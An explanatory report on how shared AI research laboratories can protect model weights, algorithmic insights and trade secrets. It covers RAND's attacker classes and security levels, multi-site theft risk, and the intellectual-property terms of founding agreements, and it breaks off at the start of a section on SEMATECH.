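# Protecting model weights and trade secrets in shared AI research organisations

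## What a shared AI laboratory holds and why sharing makes it harder to protect

A shared AI laboratory is a research body in which several institutions or states hold or use the same AI models and methods. Its members may be companies, universities or governments. They usually join because a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) costs more to train than most institutions can pay alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the leading training run of 2025 at about half a billion dollars and projects $6.6 billion for 2028. The resulting models and methods are easy to copy, and whoever copies them gets much of the benefit for free. A shared laboratory therefore has to keep them secret, even though the people with access to them work for different employers, under different laws, and sometimes for rival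 companies.

### Weights, insights and trade secrets

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The model weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them, using an enormous amount of text and other data, until the outputs are good. The trained weights are stored in a file, and a copy of that file works exactly as well as the original. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

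Someone who steals that file and has enough chips to run it has a working model the same day, without paying for the training or doing the years of research before it. They can also retrain the model for purposes its makers would have refused, and study it for clues about how it was built.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, sorts insights by the stage at which they apply: before and during the main training run, in the cheaper training that follows it, and when the finished model is answering users. Some insights are very large, such as a training pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit in a sentence. One of the study's examples is a 2022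 finding about how to divide a computing budget between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. It can be put roughly as "For a fixed compute budget, train a smaller model on more data", which is 63 characters, about sixteen billion times smaller than the terabyte of weights. The finding is public now, but while it was secret, one employee could have disclosed it in conversation.

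The size of a secret also doesn't indicate its value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their expert workshop thought that even the attention mechanism, used in nearly all current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

A thief who steals an insight rather than a weight file gains the ability to build models, and to keep building them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances in method halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance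 in language models about every eight months. At that rate, the computing power needed falls in a year by a factor of 2<sup>12/8</sup>, or nearly three, so a laboratory that stole a full year of this progress could do the same work with roughly a third of the chips. It would still need chips, data and good engineers, and a thief without them would have to sell the insight to someone better equipped.

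In law, a trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable measures to keep secret. It can include model weights, research insights, unpublished data and supplier terms. A patent holder publishes the invention and can sue anyone who uses it, whereas the holder of a trade secret loses protection once the secret is out and has no claim against a rival who discovers the same thing independently. Abecassis and colleagues point out that frontier AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets, because a patent would force them to reveal crucial technical information. Sharing within a joint body can weaken this protection, because a court may doubt that a member took reasonable measures if it passed its methods to several partners without firm rules.

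### The kinds of shared laboratory

In the simplest arrangement, a company copies its model's weights onto a public laboratory's machines and government scientists use them there, as with OpenAI's models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Some partners go further and do research jointly. In October 2026 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, and the French AI company Mistral agreed to develop models together, according to *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie*, a notice from Nikhef, the Dutch institute for particle physics. *Cambridge role in new AI research lab courtesy Canada-UK alliance* (Quested, 2025) describes a five-year joint laboratory between the information company Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London, with University of Cambridge staff taking part.

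A consortium pools the money and people of several firms, often with government backing. In a brief for Public AI (2025), Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle proposed an "Airbus for AI", an international public-private frontier laboratory modelled on the company that European governments put together in the 1970s to compete with Boeing. That remains a proposal, but Europe now plans something similar. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French presidency, announced the European Future AI Lab (EFAI) on 2 December 2026. EFAI has the backing of seven countries and will run as a non-profit on public computing time plus €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the initial funding as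 more than €1 billion and the expected start as the second quarter of 2027, so EFAI has no weights to protect yet.

A treaty organisation would have states as its members. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, floated a "CERN for AI" in Geneva in 2017, as GCSP, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, recounts, and the phrase has since come to cover many different plans. CERN itself rests on an international treaty, takes only public money, and has a council to which each member country sends one scientific and one political delegate; Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* lists these among the reasons for its success and complains that the Commission's AI initiatives copy none of them. No treaty body for frontier AI exists. The designs on offer range widely:

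- Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), in *A Joint International AI Lab*, written for the Canadian think tank CIGI, take Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, as a precedent for how to run the place. They weigh an international laboratory against a purely American "AGI Manhattan Project", and they count preventing leaks among its main security problems.
- Abecassis and colleagues want a partnership of mid-sized AI powers with a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states. They leave open whether members would license the models, use them through a central operator or release them to everyone, and they concede that multinational frontier development has no direct precedent.

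A distributed open project does much of its work without a central laboratory. The main example is Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched in April 2026. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) describes how each participating institution receives a shared base model, trains it further on its own data and machines, and sends back the changes to the weights but never the data. The project then reviews and merges the changes and sends out an improved base model for the next round. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) reports that four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained models this way by 1 September 2026. The project is still small in scale. Its roadmap includes a small model trained from scratch by the end of 2026 and, if the computing power, data and money are available, a frontier-scale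 attempt no earlier than summer 2027.

Tapestry's weights are meant to be open, so what needs protecting is each partner's data. A closed laboratory that used the same design would need to protect the weights instead. In the September trials, halving the number of times the sites merged their weights made the result about a third worse. The laboratory would therefore have reason to merge often, but each merge would send secret weights over a network to another institution.

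### What sharing changes

Suppose a company that keeps its weights in two data centres and its methods among a few hundred staff becomes a joint body with seven members. Each member wants its own researchers to use the model, and some want a copy at their own sites. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the defender's job as hardening the places where insights are held and reducing the number of those places. Sharing makes that reduction much harder, because its purpose is to give more institutions access.

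The staff also have different employers. Even the second of RAND's five levels of protection includes security training, lists of who may access what, and a set procedure for people who leave. A single company can require these of all its employees. A shared laboratory can cancel a visiting researcher's badge, but it usually can't dismiss her, and her employer may be the one that benefits from what she learned. If she takes a method to a firm in another country, the laboratory has to work out whose law applies and which court will hear the case before it can argue that the method was stolen.

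Rivalry between members also makes a consortium harder to protect than an ordinary company, because competitors work inside the organisation. Abecassis and colleagues say that any agreement must protect the intellectual property members bring with them and also provide for sharing what they develop together, including industrial secrets. That is the right goal, but it is hard to enforce when the same researcher knows both kinds of information. Members may also disagree about whether to keep secrets at all. Abecassis and colleagues count it as a benefit that states with differing interests would find it harder to withhold a technology from the world, though the person in charge of security would probably disagree.

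Finally, the state or member that hosts the weights on its territory has powers that no other member has. Its police can enter the data centre, its courts can issue orders to the staff, and its grid supplies the power. Abecassis and colleagues similarly argue that a foreign provider of rented computers could cut off access, tamper with the model or exploit its physical access to the machines, at least until hardware security improves a good deal. A treaty can reduce the risk from a host. CERN's convention gives it the privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental organisation, which Chatham House, the British policy institute, credits with insulating it from political pressure. Such immunities protect against court orders but would do much less against a government that had decided to break the treaty.

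### Theft, leakage and appropriation

These changes increase three separate dangers. The familiar one is theft by outsiders who have no right of access. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* recounts how a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design their models. Even perfect protection of the weights would not have prevented this, because the information came from staff messages.

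Members' staff can leak material, deliberately or through carelessness, without breaking in, because they already have access. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 a staffer at the Department of Government Efficiency, a United States government body, accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models belonging to the company xAI. The situation was much like that of a small shared laboratory, since one organisation's employee exposed another organisation's models. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human routes, such as recruiting an employee or coaxing one into talking, as highly feasible even for weak attackers.

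Only joint bodies face the danger that a member will appropriate the weights. The host could keep them and shut the others out, or a member could leave with its copy. Neither requires hacking, because the member holds the weights lawfully until it breaks the agreement. Hardly any shared body has held frontier weights, so there is little evidence on how likely this is, and the worry rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. Tapestry's designers still take it seriously. Christopher Nguyễn of the company Aitomatic, who co-organised its planning workshop, called the principle "anti-capture" and said, "You can't participate and then have things yanked from you". He wants the architecture to guarantee this, because a partner can change its strategy and a contract may not stop it.

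Protecting the weights from outsiders conflicts with protecting members from the host. The best defence against outsiders is to keep the weights in very few places, but that makes the host more powerful. Giving every member a copy is the surest protection against a host that seeks too much control, but it creates more places for outsiders to attack and more staff who could leak the weights. Tapestry can give every member a copy because it wants its base model to be open. For laboratories that can't do this because their weights are secret, one proposal, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, would split control over a single set of weights.

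### Could pooling be safer?

It may be fairer to compare a shared laboratory with several companies or national projects, each guarding its own frontier weights, than with a single company, as this section has done so far. Pooling has an advantage in that comparison. Suppose five separate laboratories each have a one-in-ten chance of losing their weights in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them loses its weights is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 percent. A joint laboratory that replaced all five could be four times as likely as any one of them to lose its weights, and the overall chance of a loss would still be no higher.

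A shared laboratory might well leak less, since five budgets would pay for one set of defences. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the security of frontier companies at about level 3 on the scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues drew up for RAND, which is enough to disrupt criminal syndicates and insiders but not better-resourced attackers. Reaching a higher level can take hardened buildings, government-style vetting of staff and other state help. A body with governments among its members is better placed to get that help than a start-up.

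These sums assume that the joint laboratory replaces the other five. If the five carry on and it becomes a sixth with the same one-in-ten risk, the chance of at least one loss rises to 47 percent. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, notes that this is one of the points on which plans for a "CERN for AI" differ. Some would consolidate AI development, while others would operate alongside existing companies. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, another CIGI proposal, belongs to the first group, since it would permit very high-risk AI only inside an international joint laboratory. EFAI and the partnership of mid-sized powers belong to the second, so they would add another target.

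Even with full consolidation, the joint laboratory's risk would not stay at one in ten, because attackers would know that everything was in one place and would spend more on getting it. The argument for consolidation is also much stronger for weights than for insights. Merging five laboratories can reduce five sets of files to one, but it doesn't reduce the number of researchers in the same way, and each researcher is then likely to know methods that used to belong to the other four laboratories.

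## Setting the level of protection

A shared laboratory's risk of losing its secrets depends on who wants them and how much they can spend. No laboratory can defend everything against everybody, so before choosing a building, its founders need to identify the assets they hold, decide the strongest attacker each asset must withstand, and set the level of protection that would stop that attacker. RAND has published two scales for this purpose, one for weights and one for algorithmic insights. It wrote both for a single organisation, so a shared laboratory has to adapt them.

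### Listing the assets

The list of assets to protect should cover more than weights and methods. A thief could also take copies of a model saved during training, backups, or versions that members have adapted for their own uses. The keys that decrypt these files belong on the list too, as do the trade secrets each member brings. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of protection, adds two assets that are easy to forget: the data that goes into a model, through which an attacker could plant a hidden flaw, and the model's outputs, which a rival could use to train an imitation.

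For each insight, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest asking who needs it for their work, where people have recorded it, whether outsiders could infer it from the model's behaviour, and how long it will stay valuable. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in that behaviour, but the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, was obvious to anyone who used one, so secrecy could not have protected it for long after release. They don't prescribe separate defences for each type of insight, because one training recipe may exist as code, as a document and in its developers' memories, and a thief needs only one of these.

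The founders should also note the risk of someone copying each asset, tampering with it or cutting off access to it. RAND's levels deal almost entirely with copying, so a laboratory whose members fear that the host will lock them out needs other protections, however high its level.

### Five classes of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The insight study uses the same classes.

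| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders |
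| OC4 | 100 specialists with state support | One year | $10 million | Standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The classes describe operations, so one intelligence service can appear in two of them. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A laboratory that expects a hostile state to take an interest in it still has to judge how high a priority it would be, because an OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 one.

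RAND places insiders in OC3 alongside criminal syndicates because robust defences against the two cost about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but already has access. The grouping works for an insider acting alone. If an intelligence service bribes the researcher or gets its own candidate hired, the laboratory faces an insider's access combined with a state's resources. A member government could do the same with staff it has seconded, so a shared laboratory should plan for some insiders well above OC3.

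The headcounts are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers attacks from December 2025 to August 2026, found that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. One person with a good model may now do work that used to take a team. Organisations would be safer treating RAND's figures as amounts of skilled work rather than numbers of people, and expecting OC3 attacks from groups much smaller than ten.

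### How RAND built the levels

For the weight study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists. It compiled 38 attack vectors, which are distinct techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights, such as stealing a password, bribing an employee or staging an armed break-in. Most have been used in real attacks. The experts then judged how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each technique against an average technology company with basic defences, scoring feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

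Those scores helped determine the five security levels. RAND generally put a defence at the lowest level at which the matching attackers scored above 1 on the technique it guards against. For example, if only OC4 and OC5 attackers could manage a technique, the defence against it first appears at level 4. This is true of eight of the 38 techniques, so a company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against those eight.

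The scores are less precise than they look. Most experts commented on a minority of the techniques, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on estimates they thought were wrong. The published numbers roughly reflect the middle of the experts' opinions and are not calculated averages. A high score means that the technique would help a thief, but the thief might still fail to get the weights. Each score also covers only one attempt, so a laboratory that faces many attempts runs a higher total risk.

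Experts largely agreed about the three weaker classes of attacker but agreed much less about the two strongest. Some thought level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. One reason to favour the more pessimistic view is that many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

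Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the insight scale on 20 July 2026. They consulted 20 experts, ten of them at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts answered yes or no to whether an attack was feasible and whether defences could reduce the risk. The researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale and compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find levels that were too weak or too strict.

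Their list has 44 attack vectors: 38 from the weight framework, some of them adapted, and six new ones. Five of the new vectors depend on a person seeing, hearing or remembering something: surveillance from outside the organisation, surveillance from inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing a secret out in conversation, and hiring or questioning former employees. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later reveals secrets.

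Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI research. This is a weakness because researchers would bear most of the burden of the stricter measures and know best which ones their colleagues would evade. Neither study tested its levels by attacking a laboratory that had reached them, so the levels remain informed judgements about how much protection should be enough.

### What each level buys

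The weight levels run from WSL1 to WSL5 and the insight levels from ISL1 to ISL5. Each level is meant to stop the attacker class with the same number, and each includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Main additions for weights | Main additions for insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reputable cloud provider, multifactor login, access logs | Intrusion detection, private instances for testing models |
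| 2 | Weights only on servers, tracked copies, outside security reviews | Need-to-know sharing, encrypted devices, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Few authorised people, restricted software interfaces, approval by several people | Formal classification, compartments, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Shielded rooms, disconnected networks for sensitive work, travel rules |
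| 5 | A completely isolated network, very few permitted suppliers | Government-style clearance, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly what any careful company would do anyway. WSL2 already takes the weights off laptops, which improves security a lot for little trouble, but the same can't be done for insights because researchers write code and notes on their own machines. Level 2 also doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks to a system at that level. In a shared laboratory, some colleagues work for rivals, so level 3 is the practical minimum for anything one member wants to keep from another.

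Protection above that level quickly becomes more demanding. RAND's benchmark for weights requires two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5, because RAND reasons that a capable state will know of flaws in some layers that nobody else has found. In 2024 RAND judged that achieving level 5 was "currently not possible", partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

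The insight scale builds on the weight scale. To reach ISL3, an organisation first protects the underlying models at a suitable weight level and then adds the insight measures. Guarding a method closely does little good if the model is left exposed, because the weights contain clues to the method.

The opposite arrangement can make sense. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that chooses WSL4 and ISL2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to target its weights. A shared laboratory has a further reason to consider this, because it can lock the weights in one building however many members it has, but ISL4 would mean restricting the travel, devices and workplaces of researchers employed by, say, seven different institutions.

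The risk is that a thief who can't steal the model steals the instructions for building one. States with plenty of chips are best able to use those instructions, and they are also the attackers that WSL4 is meant to stop. So the split is easiest to justify when the laboratory's methods are close to what others have published and most of the model's value comes from the money spent on training it.

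### Why level 5 takes years to prepare

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, produced the draft standard for level 5. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group describes itself as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, working with AI companies, data-centre operators, chip providers and national security specialists. Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati and four colleagues wrote version 0.1, which appeared in March 2026. They want frontier laboratories to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

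The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), as updated on 4 June 2026, has 43 controls in ten families, including access control, personnel security and supply chain. Each control adds instructions for AI to an entry in NIST SP 800-53, the United States government's catalogue of security controls. The list is deliberately incomplete and concentrates on measures that take years to put in place, because no laboratory could add those during the final six months.

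Thiergart and colleagues base their building requirements on the American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier, with shielding against stray radio signals and no wireless equipment inside. The rules prohibit windows unless a safety code requires them. Converting an ordinary office to this standard could mean rebuilding much of it.

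The chips require even earlier planning. Level 5 needs AI processors that protect the weights even after an attacker has taken over the host computer. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for part of this protection, and that commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks. Vendors decide on such features years before a chip goes on sale, so a laboratory that wants them has to ask while the chip is being designed. A small laboratory may have trouble persuading a vendor to add them, which is one practical argument for pooling.

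Staff are the third bottleneck. The standard sorts people into five tiers of vetting. Only those in the top tier may enter the protected area without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. A laboratory therefore needs a good number of fully vetted people to run even one shift. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could be thorough enough or governments would have to take part.

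That question is harder for a multinational body, because the members would have to agree on whose government does the vetting and what it may tell the others. The standard also makes the organisation's chief security officer, or a site manager, responsible for approving each facility. Members might reasonably refuse to rely on an officer the host appointed. They could appoint one jointly, but they would need to do so before construction starts.

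Timing is a problem even for a laboratory that doesn't need level 5 yet. If the European Future AI Lab opened in ordinary offices in 2027 and later wanted level 5 by the task force's target date, it would have roughly two years to find another site, equip it and vet the staff. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposed a national effort to get American AI to that level, because a company can't be expected to manage it on its usual schedule. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that AI companies face state threats that no company can handle alone.

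### Where the leading companies stand

The most recent public evidence comes from a risk report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the report to 14 August 2026 and says that it covers the period to 15 July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the document, Anthropic designed its weight protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that use zero-days (software flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about). Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently provides that level of protection.

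Anthropic's stated protection makes an exception for sophisticated insiders, whom its February 2026 risk report defines as those who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. Many of the people best placed to steal the weights would fit that description. RAND's OC3 includes insiders as well placed as a senior member of the research team, so Anthropic's stated protection falls somewhat short of a full level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier companies at about level 3, which seems right for outside attackers but generous for insiders.

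Anthropic's scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards the company links to more capable models, includes RAND's level 4 in its recommendations for all developers, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. That is at least one level above what Anthropic says it has achieved.

All of this is a company's description of itself. The August report lists ten security controls, including approval by a second person for access to weights and limits on how much data can leave, but Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of them. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for auditing AI companies' security seventh among the field's most important priorities. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such audits, but the audits are still needed. A shared laboratory that admits a frontier company can't assume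 that the company brings level 4 security with it, and a member's claim to have reached level 3 is weak evidence until someone else has checked it.

### One laboratory, many copies

RAND's study on securing model weights covers five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the developer's own use, public access over the internet, and "on-premises deployment", in which a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines. On-premises deployment is the closest to a shared laboratory, but a member that holds a copy at its site is a co-owner of the model, not a customer buying its use, and may object to inspections of its data centre.

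The first adaptation is to set one level for the whole arrangement rather than for its most secure site. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate attack vector. A laboratory that keeps one copy of its weights at WSL4 and another at WSL2 protects them only to WSL2, because a thief can target the less secure copy.

The number of copies matters even when every site is equally good. Suppose ten sites each hold a copy, and each has a 2 percent chance of theft in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a site escapes is 0.98, so the chance that all ten escape is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.82. That leaves

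1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.18,

an 18 percent chance that a thief robs at least one site. One theft is enough. Over five years the figure rises to 64 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single site. To bring the ten-site laboratory back to a yearly risk of 2 percent, each site would have to cut its own risk to about 0.2 percent, a tenfold improvement everywhere.

The 2 percent figure is only an illustration, because nobody has published a reliable yearly rate of theft for frontier weights and RAND's feasibility scores can't provide one. The calculation still shows how quickly a small risk accumulates when a laboratory takes it repeatedly.

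The sites' risks are unlikely to be fully independent. The sites may run the same software, for example, so that one flaw exposes all of them. Suppose that half of each site's 2 percent risk comes from a shared flaw that would expose every copy at once, and half from local causes. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10 percent, because some thefts that would have happened separately now happen together. If the risks were perfectly correlated, the chance would fall to 2 percent. Whatever the correlation, it cannot exceed 20 percent, the sum of the ten separate risks, so the calculation for independent sites is already close to the worst case.

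The comparison does not show that identical systems are safer, because it holds each site's risk at 2 percent, and a shared flaw often raises that risk. If the flaw added a 1 percent chance of exposing every site to the original 2 percent risk at each, the total would rise to 19 percent. Identical sites also give attackers more reason to prepare, since whatever works at one will probably work at the other nine.

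A weak member adds more risk. If nine sites keep their 2 percent risk but the tenth has a 20 percent risk, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98<sup>9</sup> × 0.80, or about 33 percent. Halving the risk at all nine good sites would lower this only to 27 percent, while removing the weak site's copy would lower it to 17 percent. The weak site's share of the risk would probably be even larger in practice, because attackers who learned of it would focus on it.

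So the laboratory should spend any additional security money on its weakest site, or give that member remote access to the model instead of a copy. This may be diplomatically awkward. Anthropic says protecting weights is getting harder partly because computing capacity is growing across providers with uneven security. A consortium that promises every member a copy builds in the same unevenness.

The same arithmetic applies to insights, with each person who knows one counting as a copy. If 200 researchers know a method and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of a leak is again about 18 percent. The laboratory can lower that chance by limiting how many researchers know each method.

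No level on either scale protects properly against the host. RAND's analysis of state attackers mostly assumes a foreign government working in secret, and RAND warns that organisations will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. Raising the level from 4 to 5 would make it harder for the host to take the weights, but members who distrust the host need a way to stop it from using them on its own.

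### A sample inventory

A hypothetical laboratory has seven members and trains a frontier model at one host site. The members run the previous model in their own data centres, and their researchers work together on new methods. The following levels of protection would be defensible.

| Asset | Strongest attacker to plan for | Level | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the newest model | A standard state operation (OC4) | WSL4, in a building that could reach WSL5 | A thief could run the model at once |
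| Keys that decrypt those weights | The same (OC4) | WSL4 | A key is short enough to write on a card, so limits on data transfer don't protect it |
| Weights of the previous model, at members' sites | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | WSL3 at every site | The file may reveal methods that are still secret |
| Unpublished methods, including those members brought with them | Insiders working for rival members (OC3) | ISL3 | ISL2 does not cover insiders, and ISL4 would restrict seven employers' staff |
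| Routine code and experiment logs | Professional hackers (OC2) | ISL2 | Many people need them, and most lose their value quickly |

Some of these choices are debatable. If another developer released a model as good as the previous one for anyone to download, the third row could drop to WSL2, provided the old weights no longer revealed any secrets. A method expected to cut training costs tenfold might warrant ISL4 and a very short list of people who know it. If the founders believe that a member government is recruiting seconded researchers, ISL3 is too low for the fourth row as well.

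The first row is the hardest to meet, since it calls for more than any frontier company is known to have achieved. The founders could wait until the site is ready, but a two-year delay might leave them without a frontier model. They could instead open at WSL3, train only models no more capable than those anyone can already download, and move to WSL4 before training more capable ones. Thiergart and colleagues take a similar approach to level 5, which applies only to models that pass a capability threshold the organisation has set. The members should agree on such a threshold before training begins, because once they have paid for a model they will be reluctant to leave it switched off until the site is ready.

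## Writing the founding agreement: what members bring, own and take away

A shared laboratory that keeps its weights in a shielded building can still lose its methods lawfully if its members never agreed who owned those methods or what a departing member could keep using. Members should settle these questions in the founding agreement before anyone contributes anything, because afterwards the member with the best secrets can use them as leverage over the others. The agreement also affects whether a member can sue over a theft.

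### What the law expects of the holder

The common standard for trade secrets comes from Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. The holder must have taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep the information secret. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive uses nearly the same words, and the 2016 US Defend Trade Secrets Act requires "reasonable measures". A company can sue under the US act or under the national laws that implement the directive, but only governments can enforce TRIPS, and only against one another.

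None of these laws requires the holder to keep the secret to itself. If seven members know a training method and each has promised to keep it confidential, the method is still a trade secret, because outsiders don't know it. Companies routinely share secrets with their suppliers on this basis. Protective measures don't have to be perfect either. Courts ask what was sensible given the value of the secret, so a defendant can use a laboratory's own classification against it, for example if the laboratory rated a method ISL3 but left the file on a drive that every visiting researcher could open.

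Careless disclosure can end protection permanently. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court stated that a holder who reveals a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. Even a signed confidentiality agreement may not prevent this loss. In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), a company had shown its disk-drive technology to two others under an agreement that required it to confirm in writing which spoken disclosures were confidential. It failed to send the confirmations, and a US appeals court held that it had lost protection for what it disclosed.

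A joint laboratory would soon break such a rule, since its researchers explain methods to each other at whiteboards. A safer rule makes everything people learn inside the laboratory confidential until the laboratory releases it. The laboratory should also keep a list of its most valuable methods, because a court will want to know exactly what the secret was.

The duty of confidentiality should last as long as the information stays secret. Five years is a common term for confidentiality agreements, but some American courts have treated the end of a fixed term as the end of protection. Many member governments have freedom-of-information laws, so a separate clause should commit governments to using the exemptions for trade secrets and warning the owner before releasing anything.

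### What members bring and what they make together

Contracts for joint research usually distinguish the knowledge each member brings in (background) from the knowledge the members produce together (results). The members have three main options for each.

| Option | Background | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | The member keeps the method at home | The team that produced the result keeps it from other members, usually for a set time |
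| License for the project only | Joint staff may use the method in joint work; the member still owns it | The laboratory owns the result, and members may use it only in joint work |
| Pool | Every member may use the method in its own business | Every member may use the result in its own business |

Withholding is the safest option for the owner, but a laboratory whose members all withhold their best methods will train a mediocre model. Pooling gives the members the most to work with but spreads each secret to every member's staff. A project-only licence is probably a sensible compromise for most background, but the joint staff include people on loan from rival firms, who will remember the method when they return to those firms.

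The default rules on jointly owned results can put trade secrets at risk. Unless the owners agree otherwise, the standard grant terms of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, let each joint owner license a result to outsiders without the others' consent, provided it gives them notice and fair compensation. That is tolerable for a patent, which is public anyway, but one licence to a careless outsider could end a trade secret for everyone. The laboratory should therefore own the results itself or require every owner's consent to a licence.

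The trained weights are also a joint result, combining the background of several members. Nobody can reliably remove one member's contribution without retraining the model, so the agreement should say that a member who withdraws a licence can't demand the deletion of existing models.

### When a contributor leaves

Suppose a company contributes a training method that cuts the computing power needed for a given model by 30 percent. Over two years, joint staff improve the method and cut the remaining requirement by another 20 percent. The laboratory now needs 56 percent of the original computing power (0.7 × 0.8), and the company gives notice that it is leaving.

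Suppose a member company licenses a training method to the shared laboratory, and the laboratory develops an improvement that only works on top of it. If the licence ends when the company leaves, the laboratory can no longer use either. The next model then needs 1/0.56 times as much computing power, so a training run that would have cost $1 billion costs about $1.8 billion. The company could use the threat of leaving in every negotiation, long before it left.

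If the members pool everything, a company that leaves takes both its method and the improvement to it, but its rivals keep the method permanently. A company that foresees this may never contribute the method.

It is better to let the laboratory's licence survive the company's departure, but only for joint work. The laboratory owns the improvement, and the company may pay to use it in its own models but may not pass it on. This leaves a current secret outside the laboratory's security, so the company would have to keep protecting it at the agreed level and accept audits after it left. The laboratory could instead refuse to license the improvement, but it would then have to prove that the company wasn't using it anyway, which is hard when a training method leaves little trace in the finished model. The laboratory would probably gain more by charging a fee that the company will pay.

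Any of these arrangements needs a dated record of what the company brought. Without one, both sides can claim the extra 20 percent. The company can keep the full description private and deposit only its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single letter. It would then produce the description only if there is a dispute.

The record doesn't address what the company's researchers have learned by the time they return. The EU directive leaves employees free to use the experience and skills they honestly acquired in their normal work, and the American act doesn't let a judge keep someone out of a job merely because of what she knows. A contract can forbid a returning researcher to use the improved method, but she keeps the skill she gained, and in this field it is hard to tell which of the two she is using.

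### SEMATECH: rivals that shared their tools

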